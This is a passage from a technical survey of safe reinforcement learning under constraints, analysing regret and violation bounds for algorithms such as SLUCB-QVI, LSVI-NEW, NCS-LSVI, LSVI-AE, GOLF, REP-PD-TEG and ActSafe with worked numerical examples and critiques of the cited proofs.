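This regret bound grows as H³ because κ contains a factor of H, although Amani and colleagues call κ a constant and describe the regret as nearly matching that of unconstrained algorithms. With ten features, ten steps and margins of 0.5, κ is 41. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound then falls below the trivial bound HK only after about 170 million episodes, compared with 100,000 for LSVI-UCB. The maximum also means that one state with a tiny margin worsens the bound for the whole problem. This comes from the last simplification, since the proof only adds up bonuses in the states the agent visits.

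*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap in the original proof and repairs it. The repair keeps the √K rate and adds a factor of √log(1/τ).

### Star-convexity

The argument for κ works only if the intermediate action exists. Amani and colleagues therefore assume star-convexity, which means that in each state, the set of available feature vectors contains the line segment from φ(x, a₀(x)) to φ(x, a) for every action a. A finite set of actions with different features can't satisfy this assumption.

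They give a two-action example of what goes wrong otherwise. The known safe action has features (1, 0) and earns nothing. The other action has features (0, 1), earns the full reward and is also safe. The agent learns nothing about costs in the direction (0, 1) by playing the known safe action, so it can never confirm that the better action is safe and loses the full reward every time. The printed example sets the cost limit τ to 2, although no cost can exceed 1, so an agent that used this range could accept both actions from the start. The argument holds if the better action costs 0.5 and the limit is 0.75.

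Randomising removes the need for star-convexity. In the variant RSLUCB-QVI, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, and only the expected cost must stay within τ at each step. Mixing two actions can produce any feature vector on the segment between theirs, so finite action sets are allowed. The regret has the same order, but the safety guarantee is weaker. For example, if two actions have costs of 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.5, the agent may take the action with cost 1 half the time.

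Amani and colleagues ran the randomised variant on Frozen Lake, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without moving onto dangerous squares. The cost of an action was the probability that it would lead to such a square, with a limit of 0.1. This risk accumulates over a path, so an agent that took actions at the limit for 20 steps would reach a dangerous square with a probability of 88%. RSLUCB-QVI performed about as well as CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to prevent unsafe actions, and used episodes one tenth as long. The run had only ten episodes and used 100 features, so it was far too short to test the regret bound.

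SLUCB-QVI, the deterministic algorithm, was tested on synthetic problems with five features, three steps and 10,000 episodes, with β treated as a tuning parameter. It never violated the limit, whereas LSVI-UCB with a fixed penalty on cost did. Raising that penalty reduced both the violations and the reward. SLUCB-QVI chooses an action by maximising over the features certified as safe, which may be intractable. The experiments avoided this problem by using features that lie on 100 line segments, each starting at the feature vector of the known safe action.

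### Unsafe states

SLUCB-QVI can check constraints one step at a time because every state has a safe action. In many real systems, some states have none. A car accelerating towards a bend may be within every limit now, but two steps later be going too fast for any action to keep it on the road.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows for unsafe states. The cost c_h(x, a, x′) depends on the next state as well as the current state and action, and must stay within the limit for every next state that has a positive probability. A state is unsafe if none of its actions meets this condition. An action can therefore be unacceptable solely because of where it may lead.

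Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the last step to build a set of certified states. At each earlier step it keeps an action only if

- the pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit for every possible next state, and
- every possible next state is certified for the following step.

A state is certified if at least one of its actions survives. This test does not depend on the probabilities of the next states, but the agent has to know in advance which next states are possible. Shi and colleagues argue that this knowledge is necessary, because the agent might never try the best action if it wrongly believed that action could lead to an unsafe state, and it might enter an unsafe state if it overlooked a possible next state.

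The agent also starts with a known safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that it can follow to the end of the episode without breaking the limit, whatever the transitions turn out to be. It knows the costs along this subgraph and at first explores only there.

Uncertainty at one step now restricts which actions the agent can take at others. The agent may know the cost of the best first action exactly and still have to avoid it, because it has not certified the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three bonuses to the usual one. They account for uncertainty about the costs of the current transition, the paths that may follow and the first step. The proof must also compare values in different states, since the agent and the optimal policy may visit entirely different ones. This comparison requires a form of star-convexity and a smoothness assumption, under which safe state-action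 pairs with similar features earn similar rewards and lead to similar features later.

Under these assumptions, LSVI-NEW is safe at every step with high probability, and

Regret(K) = Õ( dH³√(dK)/Δ_c ).

Once κ is written out, this matches the bound for SLUCB-QVI with Δ_c in place of the margin. Δ_c is the smallest margin in the known subgraph minus a penalty for how much the features of an action's possible next states differ. The penalty equals the greatest distance between such features times a bound on the norm of the unknown parameters. In the tabular case, with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, the distance is √2 whenever an action has two possible next states, and the norm bound is at least 1. The penalty is then at least √2, which exceeds any limit on a cost between 0 and 1, so Δ_c is negative and the theorem gives no bound.

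LSVI-NEW uses a linear mixture model. Shi and colleagues say they chose it because every state in a linear MDP can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. The claim about reachability is not true in general, because linear MDPs include all tabular problems, some of which have unreachable states.

### What the agent must know in advance

Roknilamouki and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with a proof that safe learning with sublinear regret requires at least one known safe action in every state. The theorem they cite says something else. It is a lower bound on the regret of any safe algorithm, of order

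max{ dH√K, H/Δ_c² }.

The case for prior knowledge, given in an informal remark elsewhere in the paper, is that without a known safe subgraph the agent cannot avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode.

A safe agent needs some prior knowledge. Suppose one of two actions costs 0 and the other costs 1, the limit is 0.5, and the agent has no information about which is which. Whatever rule it uses for its first choice, that choice is unsafe with probability at least one half in one of the two cases. But the agent doesn't need a known safe action in every state. In the setting of LSVI-NEW, some states have no safe action, and the agent only has to avoid them. With linear costs, the agent can also use what it learns in one state to certify actions in another.

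The H/Δ_c² part of the lower bound does not show that the dependence on Δ_c is necessary under the assumptions of LSVI-NEW. Its proof compares two problems that differ only in whether one action is safe. A safe agent cannot try that action to find out, and the other actions carry no information about it. In the problem where the action is safe and earns the most, the agent would never take it and would lose reward in proportion to K. These problems resemble the two-action example of Amani and colleagues, and the star-convexity assumption of LSVI-NEW excludes them.

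### Gaps in the feature space

Star-convexity often fails in practice. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car merging at a junction. It can drive slowly and let another car pass, or accelerate and go first, but anything in between would cause a collision. The allowed actions form two separate groups, with no line of allowed actions connecting them.

Such gaps invalidate the mixture argument for κ and make the covering number infinite. Unlike LSVI-UCB, which always maximises over the same actions, SLUCB-QVI maximises over a certified set that changes with the data, and the original proof did not account for this.

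In the example with u, if every u between 0 and 1 is available, raising w from 0.088 to 0.090 lowers the largest certified u only from 0.4505 to 0.4494. If only the values from 0 to 0.2 and the single value 0.45 are available, the same change disqualifies 0.45, and the agent's reward drops from 0.45 to 0.2. If the position of the isolated action varies from state to state, any two nearby values of w lead to very different rewards in some states, so no finite cover exists, just as for greedy policies in linear CMDPs. With star-convexity, small changes in the estimates have small effects, and Roknilamouki and colleagues use this to repair the proof for SLUCB-QVI.

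For feature sets with gaps, the Local Point Assumption replaces star-convexity. First, every feature vector in a small ball of radius ε around each known safe action must be available. The ball lies in the (d − 1)-dimensional plane that contains all features of a linear MDP. Second, from every action whose cost lies between τ − ι and τ, a short segment of available features must lead towards the safe action, at least until the cost has fallen to τ − ι. The rest of the feature set may have any shape.

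Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI (Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration), starts with a phase of pure exploration. At every step of this phase, the agent takes a random action whose features are at distance ε from those of the safe action. If the safe action has cost 0, these actions have cost at most ε√d, which is below τ by assumption, so they are safe even before the agent has estimated θ_{c,h}. The algorithm then continues much like SLUCB-QVI.

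Because costs are linear, the agent can learn θ_{c,h} by playing actions close to the safe action, then use it to certify actions on the far side of the gap without crossing the gap step by step. In the example with the isolated action at 0.45, playing u = 0.2 about 50,000 times reduces w enough to certify the action at 0.45.

Pure exploration also makes the certified set stable. Once the uncertainty about costs is well below ι, only actions with costs between τ − ι and τ can still be in doubt. The short segments give each of these actions a neighbour with similar features and slightly lower cost, so the agent's value changes gradually when such an action drops out of the set. These neighbours are also the intermediate actions required for the mixture argument.

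NCS-LSVI satisfies the limit at every step with high probability, and its regret is

Õ( (1 + 1/τ)√(log(1/τ) · d³H⁴K) + 1/(ε²ι²) ).

The last term comes from the exploration phase. After n plays at distance ε, the uncertainty about costs is roughly proportional to 1/(ε√n), so reducing it to ι takes about 1/(ε²ι²) plays. The assumption requires ε < τ/√d and ι < τ, so this term is larger than d/τ⁴. With ten features and a limit of 0.1, d/τ⁴ is 100,000 before constants.

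The ball assumption is also restrictive. If the feature map is smooth, a car with two continuous controls, steering and acceleration, can produce at most a two-dimensional surface of feature vectors in any one state. That surface cannot contain a (d − 1)-dimensional ball when d is greater than 3. Roknilamouki and colleagues report sublinear regret in a simulated merging task, but for a car with these two controls, the theorem applies only when d is at most 3.

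### When no safe action is known

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume only that every state has a safe action. The agent doesn't know which one it is, so violations are unavoidable, and the aim is to keep the total small. They measure it by

Σ_k Σ_h [ c_h(x_h, a_h) − τ ]₊,

which is a hard violation counted at every step.

Their algorithm, LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration), reverses the safety test. It uses an optimistic estimate ĉ_h of the cost, which is likely to be below the true cost, and plays the action that maximises

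Q̂_h(x, a) − Z_h [ ĉ_h(x, a) − τ ]₊.

The penalty weight Z_h increases with every violation, and its minimum grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The agent thus treats actions as safe until the data show otherwise, and soon almost completely avoids those that look unsafe even on the optimistic estimate. Wei and colleagues argue that taking risks early makes later episodes safer, because the agent quickly learns where the limits are.

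The problem where u ranges from 0 to 1 shows the trade-off when both agents know the cost of u = 0 and have exact estimates. The optimistic agent plays u = 1 about 100 times, at a cost of 0.9 each, before it has any reason to stop. After 10,300 plays it chooses u ≈ 0.55, which is still slightly unsafe. By then its total violation is about 690, and its total reward is about 860 more than that of the best safe policy. The cautious agent has never exceeded the limit, and its total reward is about 1,150 less than the best safe policy's.

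For linear costs and a finite set of actions, Wei and colleagues prove

Regret(K) = Õ(√(d³H⁴K)) and total violation = Õ(H√(dK)).

They also cover nonlinear costs from a kernel space, with a violation bound that depends on how hard the costs are to learn. The bounds contain neither a margin nor κ. Their comparison lists SLUCB-QVI with the same regret but omits κ, which appears in SLUCB-QVI's regret bound because the algorithm avoids violations altogether.

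LSVI-AE chooses its action using the penalised value but passes only the reward estimate Q̂_h of that action back to the previous step. When the optimistic cost of an action crosses τ, a large Z_h can make the agent switch to another action, so the reward estimate it passes back jumps. A complete proof must therefore control the covering number despite such jumps, as Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff did for CMDPs by using a soft-max policy.

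Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order d√(H³K) for the regret and √(HK) for the violation. The √K growth is therefore optimal for both, and the regret bound is within a factor of √(dH) of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

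## General function classes and learned features

Almost every algorithm so far receives a feature map in advance and relies on values, dynamics or costs being linear in it. In practice, engineers more often choose a class of functions, such as all neural networks of a given shape, and let training find useful features. One way to extend the theory in this direction is to replace the number of features with a measure of complexity that applies to any class of functions. The other is to keep the linear model but have the agent learn the features. Both are well developed for problems without constraints, but only a few results cover constrained problems.

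### The eluder dimension

In a linear model, the elliptical potential lemma limits how often new data can surprise the agent. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this count to any class of functions. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, define it in two stages. A point z is ε-independent of earlier points x₁, …, x_n if the class contains two functions g₁ and g₂ with

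√( Σ_i (g₁(x_i) − g₂(x_i))² ) ≤ ε but g₁(z) − g₂(z) > ε.

A point z is ε′-independent of earlier points if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier points but differ by more than ε′ at z, so an agent that has seen only the earlier points cannot predict the value at z. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is ε′-independent of the points before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

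For example, take the functions f(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1 and x between 0 and 1, and let ε = 0.1. The first point must be above 0.05, because two of these functions can differ by at most 2x. Each later point must exceed the square root of the sum of the earlier squares, so this sum at least doubles every time. The longest sequence is roughly

0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57, 0.8,

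with each number rounded down slightly. An eleventh point would have to lie above 1, so the dimension is 10. Halving ε adds only two points.

Step functions also have a single parameter, but their eluder dimension is infinite. Let f_t(x) be 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise, and consider the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The functions with t = 1/8 and t = 3/16 agree at 1/2 and 1/4 but differ at 1/8, and every later point has a similar pair that agrees at all earlier points but differs there. If a cost jumps at an unknown place, the agent can therefore keep mispredicting it indefinitely.

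*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) gives the dimension for some common classes. It is at most SA for a table, of order d log(1/ε) for linear functions of d features, and of order d² log(1/ε) for quadratic ones. If a fixed increasing curve is applied to a linear function, the bound grows with the square of the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest.

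Neural networks often use a unit whose flattest slope is zero, which makes that ratio infinite. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − ½), where x has length 1 and w has length at most 1. The output is positive only if x is less than 60 degrees from w. In 24 dimensions, the unit sphere can hold 196,560 points with no two closer than 60 degrees. Setting w to any one of these points makes the unit output ½ at that point and 0 at all the others. The eluder dimension is therefore at least 196,560 for ε below ½, even though the unit has only 24 parameters.

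### Unknown constraints in one-step problems

When each episode has only one step, a bounded eluder dimension is enough to control the total violation. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study an agent that sees a context x in each round and takes an action a. It then observes the round's full loss function and a noisy value of f*(a, x). The true value should not exceed 0, and the agent knows only that f* belongs to a class F.

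The agent keeps the set F_k of all functions in F that fit its past observations. It then forms an optimistic set of the actions that at least one function in F_k allows, and a pessimistic set of the actions that every function in F_k allows.

If the agent may violate the constraint, it can run a standard online learning algorithm on the optimistic set. Any action in this set exceeds the limit by at most the disagreement among the functions in F_k about that action, and the eluder dimension limits how much disagreement can add up. Sridharan and Yoo prove that

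Σ_k f*(a_k, x_k) ≤ min over α of { αK + 20 R·E(α)/α },

where R bounds the total squared error of the agent's regression and E(α) is the eluder dimension at scale α. For linear constraints, R and E are both of order d up to logarithms, so choosing α = d/√K gives a total violation of order d√K. Because the argument bounds each overshoot separately, it also limits the hard violation.

To avoid all violations, the agent must choose from the pessimistic set, and it needs some known safe actions to start with. A small eluder dimension is then not enough, for the same reason as in the two-action example of Amani and colleagues. If the cost is ⟨f, a⟩ with f unknown and the only known safe action is a = 0, the agent learns nothing about f by playing it.

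Sridharan and Yoo capture the difference with a second complexity measure. They consider rules that replace an action chosen from the optimistic set with a safe one. For each rule, they take the extra loss from the replacement and subtract κ times the remaining disagreement about the safe action, which indicates how much the agent can learn from that action. If, for some κ > 0, the long-run average of the resulting quantity is positive under every rule, no algorithm that is safe in every round can have sublinear regret. The proof covers fixed losses for which unsafe actions are exactly as good as the best safe one.

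A good rule exists if the constraint is linear, the set of actions is convex and all actions within a distance r of zero are known to be safe. The agent shrinks its chosen action towards zero until the action passes the pessimistic test, much as star-convexity allows in SLUCB-QVI. With linear losses, the regret is of order d√K/r up to logarithms, whereas the regret of the best earlier algorithm that Sridharan and Yoo know of grows as K^{2/3}. They leave problems with several steps to future work.

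### One policy and two value functions

With several steps, the agent's function class must also be compatible with the Bellman equation. Theorems for general classes usually make two assumptions:

- Realisability: the optimal action-value function Q*_h lies in the class F_h for every step h.
- Bellman completeness: if f is in F_{h+1}, then the function r_h(x, a) + E[max_{a′} f(x′, a′)] is in F_h.

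Adding functions to a class cannot break realisability, but it can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the Bellman update of every added function. Wang and colleagues make an even stronger assumption, that F contains r + E[V(x′)] for every function V from states to [0, H], whether or not V comes from the class. Linear MDPs meet this condition.

The Bellman eluder dimension of Jin and colleagues applies the eluder dimension to Bellman residuals, which are the differences between f_h and the Bellman update of f_{h+1}. It also replaces single state-action pairs with probability distributions over them, such as those that greedy policies generate. It counts how many times a new policy can produce a large average residual for some function whose average residuals were small under all earlier policies. Problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension include those with a low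 eluder dimension, provided the function class is complete.

Their algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), keeps every function in F whose squared prediction error is close to the best possible. Before each episode, it picks the function that promises the most reward from the starting state and plays the greedy policy for that function. If each reward is at most 1, the regret is of order

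H²√(dK log N),

where d is the Bellman eluder dimension and N the covering number of the class. For linear functions this is dH²√K, which is better than LSVI-UCB by a factor of √d. The drawback is that no efficient way of finding the most optimistic function is known in general.

A limited search found no regret or sample-complexity theorem of this kind for multi-step constrained problems. One obstacle is that GOLF uses a single function both to define the policy and to predict its reward. A constrained agent that chooses its policy from the composite Q-function must also estimate the policy's reward and utility separately, as in the algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff.

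The agent could estimate the reward and utility of its policy separately, but this needs stronger assumptions. The function class would have to be closed under the update that averages over π's actions, for every policy π the agent might play. Bellman completeness covers only the update that takes the maximum. The error bounds would also have to hold for all these policies at once. In linear MDPs, soft-max policies make this possible because a few vectors and matrices describe them all. With a general function class, the policies may have no such description. Alternatively, the agent can estimate only the composite value and measure the utility by playing the policy.

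### Explore first, then set the prices

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take this second approach. They represent the results of an episode as a vector v, with one entry for each constrained quantity, and look for a policy whose expected v is as close as possible to a convex target set C. For one utility constraint, C is the set of totals that are at least b.

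The method relies on an oracle, here an existing algorithm for reward-free reinforcement learning. The oracle first explores the environment without using rewards or utilities. Given any vector θ of length at most 1, it then returns a policy whose expected value of ⟨θ, v⟩ is within ε of the maximum. This guarantee must hold, with high probability, for all θ at once.

The distance from v to C can be written as

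dist(v, C) = max over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of [ ⟨θ, v⟩ − max_{x∈C} ⟨θ, x⟩ ].

The maximising θ points from the target set towards v, so −θ works as a list of prices that are high for whatever is in short supply. The algorithm has three stages:

1. The oracle explores until its guarantee holds with error ε/2.
2. For about H²/ε² rounds, the agent asks the oracle for the policy that maximises −⟨θ, v⟩ and plays it for one episode to observe v. It then moves θ by a small step in the direction v − x, where x is the point of C with the highest ⟨θ, x⟩, and scales θ back to length 1 if necessary.
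3. It returns a policy that picks one of the policies from the second stage at random.

The second stage is a primal-dual method that uses the oracle for all planning. The agent never has to estimate a policy's utility from a function class, because one noisy observation per round is enough to update the dual variables.

To maximise reward under a constraint, the agent adds the reward to v, requires the reward to reach some level, and finds the highest achievable level by binary search. In the A and B problem, a reward of 0.5 with a utility of 0.5 is achievable. If the agent requires a reward of 0.6, the best it can do is play A with probability 0.55, which misses both targets by 0.05, a distance of about 0.07. The agent can detect that 0.6 is too high if the search has an error smaller than this distance. Binary search multiplies the number of episodes only by a logarithmic factor.

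For linear MDPs, the whole procedure takes Õ(d³H⁶/ε²) episodes, nearly all of them for exploration. The regret bound of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff implies d³H⁴/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H². With ten features, 100 steps and ε = 1, these expressions equal 10¹⁵ and 10¹¹. But the reduction handles any convex constraint set, does not assume the Slater condition, and depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints. Miryoosefi and Jin apply it to tabular problems and linear MDPs, but combining it with a suitable reward-free algorithm for a richer function class would immediately give a result for constrained problems in that class.

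The method does not guarantee safety while it explores. In the first stage, the agent may react to the states it visits but not to the utilities, so it may repeat a harmful action any number of times. Violations can continue in the second stage, because each policy is the best response to a single set of constraint weights. In the A and B problem, such a policy normally plays only A or only B. Miryoosefi and Jin state that they cannot give a regret guarantee because the exploration ignores rewards. The final policy meets the constraint only to within ε, and only on average over the random choice.

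### Learning the features

A low-rank MDP has the same transition formula as a linear MDP, built from features φ and measures μ over next states, but the agent knows neither φ nor μ. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) points out that the Bellman eluder framework does not cover model-based problems, so methods that estimate a low-rank model fall outside it.

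In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove regret and violation bounds for low-rank CMDPs. They know of only one earlier work on these problems, which studies the number of samples needed to find a good feasible policy by the end of training. The agent is not given the feature map, but it is given a finite set M of candidate pairs (φ, μ) that contains the true pair. Rewards and utilities are discounted by γ, and their totals lie between 0 and 1.

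The algorithm, REP-PD-TEG, repeats these steps in round k:

1. It forms an execution policy that follows the last computed policy π_{k−1} with probability 1 − ε_k and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random, where ε_k = k^{−p}.
2. It draws a state from those that π_{k−1} visits and takes three actions in a row with the execution policy.
3. It picks the model in M that gives the highest likelihood to all the transitions seen so far.
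4. It computes an elliptical bonus from the learned features and adds it to both reward and utility. The new policy π_k maximises reward plus Y_k times utility in the learned model.
5. It updates the dual variable from the optimistic utility, with a cap of 2/ρ.

The random actions make sure the data cover every action well enough to learn the features. OPDOP also mixes in random actions, but with probability only 1/K, which hardly affects its regret. Here the probability falls much more slowly. For p = 1/4, it is still 10% after 10,000 rounds and 3% after a million.

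The guarantees therefore differ between the policies π_k that the algorithm returns and the execution policies, which include the random actions. For the returned policies,

Regret(K) ≤ Õ( |A| b̄ d² K^{1/2+p} / (ρ(1 − γ)²) ),

where |A| is the number of actions and b̄ is the cap on the bonus. The bound on soft violation is the same without the factor 1/ρ. For the execution policies, both bounds increase by about K^{1−p}/(1 − γ). A small p is good for the returned policies and a large one keeps the cost of random actions down.

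Zhou and colleagues also give a version for hard violation, REP-PD-H-TEG. It tries increasing values of the dual variable within each round and stops at the first policy that passes a pessimistic utility test. If no policy passes before the dual variable reaches K^{1/4}, it uses the last one, so violations remain possible. The growth rates are as follows:

| Algorithm and policies | p | Regret | Violation |
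|---|---|---|---|
| REP-PD-TEG, returned | 0 | K^{1/2} | K^{1/2} (soft) |
| REP-PD-TEG, executed | 1/4 | K^{3/4} | K^{3/4} (soft) |
| REP-PD-H-TEG, returned | 0 | K^{3/4} | K^{1/2} (hard) |
| REP-PD-H-TEG, executed | 1/8 | K^{7/8} | K^{7/8} (hard) |

With p = 0, all the actions in step 2 are random, and the bounds for the execution policy grow in proportion to K. The √K rate thus describes policies that the agent follows only to reach the states where it starts its random actions. For a robot that can damage itself during training, the rates for the executed policies are the relevant ones. Each of the K rounds also requires a reset and a run of about 1/(1 − γ) steps to reach the sampled state, and even the bounds for the executed policies do not count those runs.

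The paper's comparison tables omit b̄, which is of order √d under the theorem's parameter choices. Including it makes the dependence on the number of features d^{2.5} instead of the d² in the tables. With ten features, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the regret bound for the returned policies falls below the trivial bound K only after about 64 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for the executed policies, with p = 1/4, takes about 4 × 10²¹ rounds.

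The Õ notation also hides log |M|, which is only about 14 for a million candidate models but about 22 million for the technically finite class of neural networks with a million 32-bit weights. The theorems also require the agent to find the most likely model and the best policy for it exactly, and the result on hard violation needs an extra assumption about gaps between the optimistic values of actions. Zhou and colleagues tried an approximate version with neural networks on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, but their theorems do not cover that version.

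### Constraints as penalties

Some goals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible, depend on how often a policy visits each state in a way that no reward function can express. In concave utility reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a concave function of the probabilities of visiting each state. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study this problem with known features. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes if it collects fresh data for every update. If it reuses old data, it needs on the order of 1/ε², up to an error that depends on the class of policies. Neither version needs the integrals over next states that OPDOP computes.

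This framework includes constraints only as penalties in the objective, which does not guarantee that the agent meets them. In the A and B problem, suppose the agent plays A with probability p and maximises

p − (c/2) ([p − 0.5]₊)².

For c ≥ 2, the best choice is p = 0.5 + 1/c, which violates the constraint by 1/c, so a violation of at most ε requires c ≥ 1/ε. But the bound for fresh data grows with the fourth power of the objective's smoothness constant, which is at least c, so the number of episodes rises to order 1/ε⁸.

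The usual CMDP constraint, a threshold on total utility, does not in general fit the theorem's assumptions either, because it ties all states and steps together. The theorem requires the objective to be a sum of separate terms for each step, and its slope for one state-action pair may depend on the visits to only a bounded number of pairs. A limit on visits to a particular state at a particular step would meet these requirements. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, enforce convex constraints by solving a slightly stricter problem than the real one, but only for tabular problems.

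## Kernel models of the dynamics

A robot's next state is usually a smooth but nonlinear function of its current state and controls. The linear models require features that make this function linear, and few engineers could list them in advance. Kernel methods assume only that the function meets a formal smoothness condition. Three recent algorithms combine this assumption with prior knowledge of a safe policy to keep every episode safe, as OPSE-LCMDP does in linear MDPs.

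In all three, the state is a vector of p real numbers and the next state is

x′ = f(x, a) + w,

where w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The agent knows the reward and cost functions but has to learn f. Let V_c(π, f) be the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f. Every policy the agent plays must satisfy V_c(π_k, f) ≤ b.

### Kernels and confidence bands

A kernel κ(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs are, where an input z is a state-action pair. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)), equals 1 for identical inputs and is close to 0 for inputs much further apart than the length ℓ.

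Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums f(z) = Σ_i α_i κ(z, z_i) and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j κ(z_i, z_j), and the norm limits how fast the function can change:

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √( κ(z, z) + κ(z′, z′) − 2κ(z, z′) ).

If the kernel is the inner product of d features, the space consists of the linear functions of those features, and the norm is the length of the weight vector.

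To estimate f, the agent treats each coordinate as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at z and z′ have covariance κ(z, z′). Let y list the next-state values the agent has observed, u(z) the similarities between z and the past inputs, and G the similarities among the past inputs. The mean and variance of f(z) given the data are

f̂(z) = u(z)ᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and s(z)² = κ(z, z) − u(z)ᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹u(z).

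The mean f̂ is a form of ridge regression, and s is the counterpart of the elliptical bonus. If κ(z, z) = 1 and σ = 0.1, one observation at z lowers s there from 1 to 0.1. At an input with similarity 0.9 to z, the same observation lowers s only to 0.44.

The agent can turn these estimates into a band around the true function. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all inputs, coordinates and episodes k at once:

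|f̂_k(z) − f(z)| ≤ β_k s_k(z), with β_k = B + √( 2(Γ_{kH} + 1 + log(p/δ)) ).

The square-root term covers observation noise. B covers the error that would remain without noise, because an observed value constrains f at other inputs only to the extent that the norm of f is bounded. B must be at least the norm of every coordinate of f, and the agent must know it in advance.

The maximum information gain Γ_N is the largest value of ½ log det(I + G/σ²) over all sets of N inputs. It replaces the number of features. It is of order d log N for a linear kernel and (log N)^{D+1} for the squared exponential kernel on D-dimensional inputs. Up to a factor that does not depend on the number of episodes, Γ_N bounds the sum of s(z)² over the inputs the agent visits, just as the elliptical potential lemma bounds the corresponding sum in linear models.

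A further inequality converts errors in f into errors in cost. If no step costs more than C_max, then for any two dynamics f and f̃,

|V_c(π, f) − V_c(π, f̃)| ≤ (H C_max/σ) · E_π[ Σ_h ‖f(z_h) − f̃(z_h)‖ ].

The noise keeps a small prediction error from growing from step to step, because when two predictions differ by much less than σ, the next states have almost the same distribution. Vignola and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, could replace the assumption of Gaussian noise, but the number of episodes needed would then grow exponentially with the horizon.

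### ActSafe: certify first, earn later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, start with a set S₀ of policies already known to be safe. Their algorithm, ActSafe, defines the pessimistic cost P_k(π) as the highest V_c(π, f̃) over all dynamics f̃ that have stayed inside every band so far. Before each episode it enlarges the safe set. A policy π joins S_k if some policy π′ in S_{k−1} satisfies

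P_k(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b.

D bounds how much more π can cost than π′. If Δ_h is the distance between their actions at step h, and L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, then

D(π, π′) = E_{π′} Σ_h [ min{L_c Δ_h, 2C_max} + H C_max min{L_f Δ_h/σ, 1} ].

Safety follows in one line. As long as f lies in the bands,

V_c(π, f) ≤ V_c(π′, f) + D(π, π′) ≤ P_k(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b.

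The expectation in D is over trajectories in the true environment, so the agent cannot compute it exactly. The agent could use the largest distance between the two policies' actions in any state as an upper bound.

In its first stage, ActSafe does not use the reward. It plays the policy in S_k with the highest expected sum of ‖s(z)‖ along the trajectory, under whichever plausible dynamics make that sum largest. It does this because an agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify better policies. After k* episodes, ActSafe switches to the safe policy with the best worst-case reward.

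With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is safe. The final policy is also within ε of the best policy that q rounds of expansion can reach from S₀, provided that

k*/(Γβ⁴) ≥ (q + 1) H⁶ C⁴ p s₀² / ( ε² log(1 + s₀²/σ²) ),

where s₀ is the initial standard deviation and C is (1 + √p)/σ times the largest of C_max, s₀ and the maximum reward per step. The theorem in the main text omits the 1/σ from C, but the proof requires it. Since β² grows like Γ, the number of episodes grows like Γ³/ε².

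These conditions are hard to meet. With two state coordinates, 100 steps, σ = 0.1, s₀ = 1, and rewards and costs of up to 1, the right-hand side is about 3 × 10¹⁵ for ε = 10 and a single expansion, and k* is larger by a factor of Γβ⁴. A single expansion also allows only a small change to the policy. If L_f and L_c are 1 and the pessimistic cost of π′ is 10 below the limit, a policy that differs from π′ by the same amount in every state can change the action by at most 0.0001. Changing the action by 1 in this way would take about 10,000 expansions.

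The algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, according to As and colleagues, who ran a simpler one. It drops D and accepts every policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit. A policy can pass this test without being close to any policy in S_{k−1}, so the accepted policies are not always a subset of S_k, contrary to what the paper states. Each accepted policy would still be safe if the agent could compute the worst case exactly. In the experiments with Gaussian processes, however, the agent estimated the worst case as the highest cost among random simulated trajectories, and it used a large penalty instead of the hard limit.

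They tested this version on a pendulum and on a pole on a moving cart, with ten episodes of exploration each. The pendulum incurred a cost when it turned faster than a set speed. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, but it ended with a lower reward than a variant that relied on the mean estimate f̂ and OPAX, an exploration algorithm without constraints. Both of these incurred costs during exploration.

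### A conservative policy as a fallback

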